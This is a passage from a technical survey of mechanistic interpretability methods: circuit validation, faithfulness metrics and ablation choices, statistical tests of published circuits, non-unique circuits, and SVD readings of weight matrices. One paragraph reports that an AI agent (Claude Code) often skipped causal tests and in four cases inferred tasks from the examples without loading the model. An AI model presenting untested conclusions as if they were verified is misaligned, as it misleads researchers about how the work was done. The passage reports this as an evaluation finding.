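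A variable may also be spread across many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which keeps the model and the interpretation fixed and learns which directions in activation space to swap. The search optimises the agreement that IIA measures, so the final score should come from held-out inputs. *Position* (2026) adds that causal abstraction studies assume, often implicitly, that the match between activations and variables still holds under intervention.

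### Who writes the hypothesis

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still named causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. Recent work often uses interchange interventions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses them to test a proposed algorithm for belief tracking, and Mueller and colleagues use them in the part of MIB that measures how well a unit isolates a concept. According to *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), people still propose most of the interpretations, based on what they already know about the task.

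Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to automate this step with an agent called HYVE. Like the circuit-analysing agent that Haklay and colleagues tested, it receives a circuit that someone has already located, then proposes, tests and revises a role for each component. It gets at most three attempts per component.

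The benchmark has 84 small transformers and 163 components. The transformers were built to carry out known programs such as counting or sorting. Few of these circuits appear in published papers, so HYVE is less likely to answer from memory than an agent working on well-known circuits. Khan and colleagues also tested three of the language models on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B.

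| Language model | Correct role label | Correct task description | Code that ran | Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | – |

The role labels come from a list of five, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Failures more often came later, when a test covered only part of the hypothesis or the code crashed. Gemini described the small transformers' tasks best, but in Llama it often treated signals that merely correlated with the answer as causes, so results from the small transformers should not be relied on alone.

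An agent can describe a task correctly without testing its description. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HYVE's fixed steps, and it described them correctly as often as HYVE did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

HYVE is less strict than causal scrubbing because it tests components separately. In the induction study, claims that recovered 51% to 90% when tested separately recovered 35% when tested together. Jenner and colleagues constructed a false interpretation that passes every swap of a single node but fails when several nodes change at once. An obvious next step would be to have the agent combine its findings into one hypothesis and scrub the whole circuit.

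### Compact proofs

An explanation can also be tested by whether it helps prove something about the model. Running a model on every possible input proves its accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses explanations to find shorter proofs of a lower bound on accuracy. An explanation is better if it makes the proof shorter or brings the bound closer to the true accuracy.

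The experiments used one-layer transformers without MLPs that return the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Suppose the explanation is that a head attends most to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version of the proof, one could check how much more the head attends to the larger number in each of 4,096 pairs, and how reliably it copies each of the 64 numbers.

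*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the checking program as taking the model's weights and the explanation and returning a worst-case bound. This avoids a weakness of causal scrubbing, which can give a false hypothesis a perfect score when errors cancel. Such errors cannot make a valid proof guarantee more than is true, and a false explanation usually leads only to a weak guarantee.

The disadvantage is that worst-case errors build up. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) makes this explicit in a proof that proceeds layer by layer:

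error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between its inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 in four layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

Previously, researchers had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. One source of error is that several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce this overlap made the features much easier to treat separately. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron for each token, the crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% without the extra training.

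This produced meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but not for a complete model, even though the main experiments used a language model with only 33 million parameters.

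## Judging whether a discovered circuit is right

A circuit-finding program always returns a subgraph, even when the model has no small circuit for the behaviour or uses several. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of what the parts compute, but it makes sense to check first that the program found the right parts. The circuit should reproduce the behaviour (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for it (completeness) and contain nothing unnecessary (minimality).

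### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For prompt pairs, the usual formula for faithfulness is

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a value of the metric, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The clean and corrupted values come from the full model on the two prompts. The circuit's value comes from the clean prompt with the rest of the model ablated. If these values are 3.0 (clean), −1.0 (corrupted) and 2.4 (circuit), faithfulness is 3.4/4.0 = 0.85. Wang and colleagues left out the corrupted baseline and divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which here would give 2.4/3.0 = 0.80.

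A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The neuron in the ACDC example outputs 1 if either of the signals x and y is 1, and a circuit that contains only x is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. Without x, the model still outputs 1 because of y, but the circuit outputs 0, so the circuit is incomplete.

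Minimality needs similar care. If x and y can stand in for each other, removing only one doesn't change the output, so neither seems necessary. Wang and colleagues therefore counted a part as necessary if removing it changes the output once some set of other parts is gone. Removing y after x changes the output, so y belongs in the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that both tests require searching all possible subsets. The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

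### One circuit, several scores

Faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation. Suppose a circuit contributes 1.5 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A component outside the circuit outputs h, and the next step adds max(0, h − 1.5) to the logit difference. Across ordinary prompts, h is 1 or 3 equally often. It is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, so the full model's logit differences are again 3.0 and −1.0.

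| Ablation | Value of h | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 2 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Resample | 1 or 3 | 2.25 on average | 0.81 |

Miller and colleagues found differences like these in the IOI circuit. Its published score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole nodes at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median score well above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, the opposite of the example above. Ablating at every token position, rather than at specific ones, also lowered the scores.

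A circuit's score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On some real prompts their circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide a poor match on individual prompts.

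The choice of ablation can also change which circuit counts as correct. Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, can produce a model that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three of their search methods seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the comparison, and had every method score edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

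Miller and colleagues conclude that choosing an ablation is part of choosing what the circuit should explain. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. Later work has not settled on one standard, so Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT library reports results for several ablations separately.

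### Statistical tests of six published circuits

A score of 0.85 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues therefore turned the three properties into statistical tests that don't require a search through subsets:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The tests allowed the circuit's share to lie between 40% and 60%.
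- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the test adds random paths to the circuit and removes edges from them.

They applied these to two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

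| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and documentation circuits come from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's without losing faithfulness.

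A circuit can fail the equivalence test even when it closely matches the model, because the test does not measure the size of the difference between them. If a circuit's logit difference is 2.9 wherever the model's is 3.0, the model's is always higher and the circuit fails, although its faithfulness is 0.975. A circuit whose logit difference is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass.

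Comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. A circuit passed if a significance test indicated that it was more faithful than 90% of random circuits. With a sample of 100, it had to beat at least 96. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. However, ablating either circuit by resampling did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so damage under resampling is weak evidence on its own.

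### When one task has several mechanisms

All these tests assume that the model handles every prompt in the dataset in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first tested datasets for which this is plainly false. One mixed addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in each box and must then name the object in one of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the specialised circuits scored on their own tasks. Almost all its edges came from one or both of those circuits. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

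They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the subject matter or the number of items, and used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They tested each one on a related variant and counted a failure if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

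| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The best evidence for separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit worked on the other variant's questions. Pairs in which only one circuit transferred are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. Even in the seven pairs, the two circuits shared a median of 45% of the edges found in either, compared with about 3% for random circuits of this size.

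The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Compute attribution scores for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these lists of edges to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster them.
4. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on each cluster.

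The clustering cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, it put 87% to 100% of the prompts in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. In four of those seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of clusters within a task. The method can suggest that a dataset mixes mechanisms, but it can't yet reliably find subtle differences.

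### Higher faithfulness, worse behaviour

Researchers normally prefer the more faithful of two circuits with the same number of edges. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this is the better choice. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the mask-learning method Edge-SP 30 times each on four language-model tasks, and compared equal-sized circuits found by the same method.

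They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. They counted a circuit as the worse of a pair if it gave the same answer as the full model less often on 100 other prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. For Greater-Than, they instead compared how often each circuit completed the year correctly. The table gives the share of pairs in which faithfulness favoured the worse circuit, and the average number of percentage points lost by choosing it.

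| Method | Resample ablation | Points lost (resample) | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The columns differ only in the ablation used to measure faithfulness. With zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit was not much better than choosing at random.

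The resampling figures seem less alarming given how few points were lost. The test used three resampled inputs for each of 100 prompts, so one point is three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs are nearly tied, and another 100 prompts might well reverse their order. But some losses were larger in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues swapped parts of known circuits for other parts. Of the 2,879 wrong choices under resampling, 333 lost at least five points.

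Some reversals also arise because the two measures capture different things. If the model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but the wrong answer. One that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has the right answer but a divergence of 0.69. Switching to logit difference or probability difference did not solve the problem, since these metrics gave the worse circuit the better score about as often.

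Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to context distortion, in which ablation changes the inputs to the remaining parts of the model. A circuit may score well because it works well on these unusual inputs. They took 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored the full model's signals at some of the ablated connections, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, so this shows that the altered inputs can cause a reversal, but not that they cause most reversals. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself.

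### Several circuits that fit equally well

A better scoring method would not help choose between circuits that all deserve a perfect score. For example, a small network with four hidden neurons might be meant to compute XOR, which is yes if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. An output above 0.5 counts as yes.

| a, b | p = ReLU(a − b) | q = ReLU(b − a) | s = ReLU(a + b) | t = ReLU(a + b − 1) | Output p + q + s − 2t |
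|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons p and q answer every question correctly when the other neurons are set to zero, and so do s and t. The two circuits share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. The first checks for "a but not b" or "b but not a", while the second checks for "at least one, but not both". Six of the 15 possible sets of neurons give perfect answers. The most accurate account of this network is that it computes the answer twice, once with each pair. A completeness test would reject either pair alone, because the other pair still works when that one is removed.

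Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the competing explanations of trained networks. One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Starting from a candidate algorithm did not single out one explanation either. When they tested two algorithms by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction, they found 159 perfect matches in the network, with some for each algorithm.

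The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts include many near-duplicates, and a circuit only had to give the right answers to be counted. Requiring it to match the output value as well would rule out some candidates, but p and q would still tie with s and t in the example above. Choosing the smallest circuit would not break that tie either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

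One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If two circuits both predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, and edits based on either have the intended effect, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. This is a good defence of circuits as tools for pruning or editing, but it is weaker when someone wants to know which computation the model performs, for instance to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs where the two circuits might differ.

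Researchers can also measure how much the discovered circuit varies. Punzo and colleagues found their animacy circuits three times with different prompts, and the circuits shared between 80% and 100% of their edges. Such stability rules out the circuit being an accident of the sample. But a method that always selects p and q over s and t would also be stable, and it would miss half the network's mechanism.

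### Models with a built-in circuit

Another approach is to train a model to use a known circuit and see whether the search finds it. Tracr models have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, unlike those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with more realistic weights. Of these, 85 use circuits from Tracr programs, and the other uses a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

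Each step of the program is assigned to particular heads or MLPs. Training runs interchange interventions on these parts and penalises any difference between the model's output and the program's. It also swaps the activations of unassigned parts and penalises any change in the model's output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits best, with no significant difference between them. Plain EAP did poorly, apparently because these models have very small gradients. The small gradients may be a side effect of training the models until they passed every swap, so EAP's result may not apply to ordinary models. Each model is also tiny and performs only one task. Parts outside the circuit had no effect under mean ablation but did under zero ablation, so even in these models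 the "true" circuit depends somewhat on the type of ablation.

The identifiability problem remains even when a model's circuit is known. When Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on ten InterpBench models, it returned 25 to 30 different circuits per model, all the same size as the built-in one. On average, these circuits reproduced the model's answers at least as often as the built-in circuit did. Researchers can use InterpBench to check whether a method found the intended edges, but with an ordinary model they have only its behaviour to go by.

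### A procedure for checking a circuit

No single test can establish that a circuit is right, but the following checks expose most of the known problems.

1. **Use held-out prompts.** Find the circuit on one set of prompts, choose its size on a second, and report results on a third. Give the spread across prompts as well as the average, and how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.
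2. **Try variants of the task.** Change the wording, the order and the number of items without changing what the model has to do. If faithfulness falls from 0.93 to 0.27, the circuit keeps only 29% of its score, and any claim should cover only the original variant. Punzo and colleagues found only partial transfer to related animacy tasks despite their circuits' high stability.
3. **Use several ablations.** Report mean and resample ablation, and add zero ablation if the circuit should include what all the prompts have in common. Also ablate the circuit while keeping the rest of the model. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is incomplete.
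4. **Compare with random circuits of equal size.** This is a low bar, which the animacy circuits cleared by 86 to 94 percentage points of faithfulness. Much larger random circuits make the test harder.
5. **Repeat the discovery.** Use new prompts each time and report the overlap, calculated as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. Then try a different search method, because repeating the same one can repeat its mistakes.

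CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, automates much of this. Its six standard checks cover faithfulness with the rest of the model patched from the corrupted run, faithfulness under outright ablation, stability across samples, robustness to changes in the prompts, comparison with baselines, and transfer to a related task. For stability, it reports both the overlap and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. For random baselines, it reports

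z = (circuit's score − average score of random circuits) / standard deviation of the random scores

so a circuit that scores 2.4, against random circuits with an average of −0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, has a z of 11.

An optional seventh check repeats the discovery and measures how consistently an edit based on the circuit has the same effect. This is the most relevant test for someone who wants to use the circuit to change the model. The transfer check needs a second dataset for the same behaviour. Seth and colleagues supply one for IOI, but users studying a new behaviour usually have to write their own. They also have to add a completeness test, because none of the six standard checks ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model.

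## Reading weight matrices with singular value decomposition

Circuit methods require prompts, and their results hold only for the behaviour those prompts bring out. Singular value decomposition (SVD) instead produces a set of candidate directions from a weight matrix alone. Researchers then have to work out what the directions mean and whether the model uses them.

### A matrix as read, scale and write steps

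A weight matrix M turns an input vector x into an output vector Mx. SVD splits this into separate terms:

Mx = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Each term multiplies the component of x along the direction v by the singular value σ and writes the result along the direction u. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The singular values are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. The matrix's rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

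Take the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1):

| Term | Direction read | Singular value | Direction written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (0, 1) |

For the input (3, 1), the dot product with the first term's input direction is 4/√2. Multiplying this by the singular value 2√2 and the term's output direction gives (8, 0). For the second term, the dot product is −2/√2 and the singular value is √2, which gives (0, −2). The two outputs add to (8, −2), which is also the product of the matrix and the input.

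The squared singular values, 8 and 2, add up to 10, the sum of the matrix's squared entries. By this measure, the first term alone accounts for 80% of the matrix, and no other single term comes closer to the whole, so people usually read the top terms first. But the singular values depend only on the matrix, not on its inputs, and a later term can write more for some inputs. For the input (−5, 6), the first term writes 2 and the second writes 11.

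Flipping the signs of both u and v leaves a term unchanged, so the choice of which end of a direction is positive is arbitrary. Researchers look at both ends for this reason.

### The OV and QK matrices of an attention head

The product W_O·W_V of an attention head's output and value matrices is its OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. The QK matrix determines where the head attends. Before normalisation, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

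x_iᵀ · W_QK · x_j / √d

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ·W_K combines the head's query and key weights and d is the head's dimension.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, both matrices are 1,024 by 1,024. But the head projects each token's vector down to 64 numbers, so each matrix has a rank of at most 64 and SVD describes it exactly in 64 terms. An OV term reads one direction at the attended token and writes another at the current token. A QK term contributes σ(u · x_i)(v · x_j), so it raises attention when the current token has one property and the earlier token has another.

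An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function between its input matrix and its output matrix, so people decompose the two separately. The input matrix reads from the residual stream and the output matrix writes to it. Each matrix's singular vectors are directions in the residual stream on one side and patterns across neurons on the other. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, a direction read by the input matrix does not pass intact to a matching direction in the output matrix.

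Papers differ on which singular vectors read and which write. Here, the right singular vectors (the v's) read and the left ones write. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes the OV matrices of the image-and-text model CLIP, uses the reverse. Anyone reusing code should check which convention it follows, because OV matrices are square and a mix-up produces no error message.

### Weights as tables of words

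Before SVD became popular for this purpose, researchers had already projected weights onto the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues did so for models with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the idea to all the weights of a full transformer, mainly GPT-2 medium. If E has one column per token, then

Eᵀ · W_OV · E

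is a table of how strongly a head promotes each token when it attends to each other token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this table has about 2.5 billion entries. Dar and colleagues therefore listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for a few of the model's 384 heads. Some heads had pairs related by gender, geography or spelling, but Dar and colleagues had picked these heads by hand.

Their other tests depended less on such choices. In about 5% of MLP neurons, the input and output weights shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens, whereas two random lists would share 0.2 on average. They also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared for the attention queries, keys and values and for the MLP input weights, but not for the weights that write to the residual stream. This is odd, since those weights affect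 the output most directly.

If different models store similar information in terms of words, the vocabulary should also help translate between them. Dar and colleagues compared BERT models trained from different random starts. When they projected the weights onto the vocabulary, most layers matched the same-numbered layer in the other model. Without the projection, the matches looked random. In a harder test, they passed activations from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary into the fine-tuned layers of a smaller model. The combined model classified film reviews with about 70% accuracy in three of 11 runs, and did no better than guessing (50%) in the other eight.

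Dar and colleagues also split each head into 64 simple terms, each pairing the value weights for one of the head's 64 numbers with that number's output weights. This split is somewhat arbitrary, because multiplying W_V by an invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_O by its inverse can change every pair without changing the head's OV matrix. SVD removes this freedom, at least when the singular values differ, by requiring the terms' input directions to be at right angles to one another, and likewise their output directions.

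### Naming singular directions by their top words

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, applied SVD to GPT-2's weights and found that many of the directions had a recognisable theme. Their procedure is short:

1. Decompose a head's OV matrix, or the input or output matrix of an MLP layer.
2. Take the singular vectors that have the same length as the residual stream, and multiply each by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token.
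3. List the top tokens at both ends of the direction.
4. Ask a language model what most of the words have in common, and use a second prompt to check its answer.
5. To test a direction, subtract its term σuvᵀ from the matrix, run the edited model, and compare the probabilities of words related to the theme.

One head in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium had separate directions for writing, recordings, journals and social media. Another head had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. MLP layers covered a wider range of themes, with one direction about politics and another about online business. QK matrices were much less readable. Millidge and Black suggest that these matrices handle syntax and position more than topics, which would make their word lists look meaningless.

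They labelled the first 40 directions of each of the 24 MLP input matrices by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70% to 80% of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected directions that clearly had several. Most directions in the later layers passed, but most in the first few layers did not.

GPT-3 then labelled the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. It found a theme in about 70–80% of these directions, rising from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. These labels are less reliable than the hand labels because GPT-3 tended to invent themes for unrelated words and its answers depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. In the hand labelling, the first direction was usually unreadable and readability declined again further down the list, but GPT-3's labels did not show this pattern.

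The editing test supported some of the labels. On a prompt that called for "fire", Millidge and Black found that removing a "fire" direction from one head lowered the probability of that word much more than removing other directions did. Removing an "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". But a single edit rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because other layers did similar work. Damaging one component of the IOI circuit can also have little effect, because backup heads can take over its role.

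### Arbitrary and blended directions

When singular values are equal, the decomposition does not determine a unique set of directions. For example, the 2-by-2 identity matrix returns every input unchanged. One valid decomposition uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) as both the input and output directions, with both singular values equal to 1. Another uses (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and any other pair of unit vectors at right angles also works. If (1, 0) stands for fire and (0, 1) for law, a program may just as validly return two directions that each mix fire and law.

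Nearly equal values are almost as bad. These two matrices differ by only 0.01 in each entry:

| Matrix | Singular values | Directions read |
|---|---|---|
| Rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) | 1.01 and 0.99 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) | 1.01 and 0.99 | (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 |

A little noise in the weights has turned both directions by 45 degrees. Only the plane that they span together is stable.

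A reader raised this problem after seeing a plot in which the OV singular values looked almost equal. Millidge and Black replied that the plot was misleading because its scale had to include the drop to zero after the 64th value. A corrected plot showed a steady, roughly exponential decline, with no values very close to their neighbours. This answers the most serious version of the objection. But if 64 values declined exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each would be only about 4% smaller than the one before, so moderate noise could still mix neighbouring directions. A simple check is to add a little noise to the matrix, decompose it again and see which directions stay nearly the same. If several change together, it is safer to describe them as a group.

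SVD also forces its directions to be at right angles, although a model's features need not be. Suppose a matrix receives one signal for dogs and another for cats. It writes (1, 0) for dogs and (0.5, 0.87) for cats, 60 degrees apart because the concepts are related. Its singular directions read

(1, 1)/√2, with a singular value of 1.22, and (1, −1)/√2, with a singular value of 0.71.

The first list would look like "pets", and the second would have dogs at one end and cats at the other. Both lists would be easy to read, but the matrix handles dogs and cats as two separate signals. Some of the opposite pairs researchers find, such as fire and ice, could arise this way.

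SVD also returns a limited number of directions, at most 64 for an OV matrix in GPT-2, so if the head uses 200 features in superposition, SVD can't list them all. Millidge and Black accepted this but thought SVD might still find a reasonable fraction of the features, or a useful average of similar ones. They were also trying sparse coding, the approach behind SAEs, which can return more directions than the matrix's rank. Some of their SVD directions plainly combined several themes, which they took as evidence that single directions can't be a complete explanation.

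### Readable words and actual use

The direction with the largest singular value is often the hardest to interpret. In Millidge and Black's lists, it usually had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. In a QK matrix, it may have nothing to do with words. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found that the top direction of one GPT-2 small head responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any later one, which a list of words would not reveal.

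Even a clear list of top tokens leaves out much of the singular vector. Millidge and Black averaged the embeddings of related words and searched for singular vectors similar to that average. When they used a singular vector's own top tokens as the query, the cosine similarity was only about 0.5, so the top tokens recovered about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

In early layers, a word list is also a poor guide to what a direction does. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, added directions from Gemma 2 2B's weight matrices to the residual stream and compared the resulting logit changes with the directions' vocabulary projections. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the final layer. These figures agree with the earlier results for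 single neurons.

Manvi and Tajreen also measured how much of a layer's real output lies along each direction. They compared ordinary SVD with SVD applied separately to blocks of the matrix's columns. On average, in the MLP output matrix of layer 12, an ordinary singular direction captured 1.5% of the output's squared length, while a direction from the blocks captured 12.2%. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of the whole matrix summarises it badly.

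That conclusion doesn't follow from these averages. The paper's default settings give 36 directions for this matrix. Ordinary singular directions are at right angles, so their shares add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.028. An average of 0.015 means they cover about 54% of the output together. The shares of the block directions would add up to 4.4, which is possible only if many of them point almost the same way. The blocks also passed the paper's criteria in all 182 matrices tested, but the program searched over several settings and kept the best passing result for each matrix.

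### Controls for word lists

People easily see a theme in 15 words, and language models do so even more readily. Millidge and Black therefore applied their method to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. This control is necessary because it rules out the possibility that any direction looks meaningful once it passes through the unembedding matrix.

Finding readable singular vectors does not establish that they are better than other directions in the same matrix, or that the model does anything sophisticated with them. Latent semantic analysis, an old search technique, also produces readable themes by applying SVD to a table of word counts for each document. A trained matrix could have readable directions simply because it reflects which words tend to appear together.

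A better test would mix three kinds of list and hide their origin from the labeller:

- top tokens of the singular vectors
- top tokens of random directions in the residual stream
- top tokens of random combinations of the same matrix's singular vectors

If the labeller finds themes in 75% of the first group, 10% of the second and 70% of the third, the matrix acts on meaningful parts of the residual stream, but SVD helps little in choosing directions within them. If it instead finds themes in only 20% of the third group, the singular vectors themselves are worth studying. The labeller should also be allowed to answer that the words have nothing in common.

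### Singular directions inside known circuits

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the model uses particular directions for a particular task. They decomposed the QK and OV matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each direction a mask value m between 0 and 1. With biases included, an OV or MLP term then contributes

σ · v · (m·x + (1 − m)·x′) · u

where x is the activation on the clean prompt, x′ is the one on a corrupted prompt, and the first dot is an ordinary multiplication while v reads the mixture. Training adjusts only the masks, with the same two-part objective as edge pruning. QK matrices are an exception, because mixing clean and corrupted activations there could produce misleading attention scores. For these, the mask only scales the term down.

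| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 33% |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 86% |

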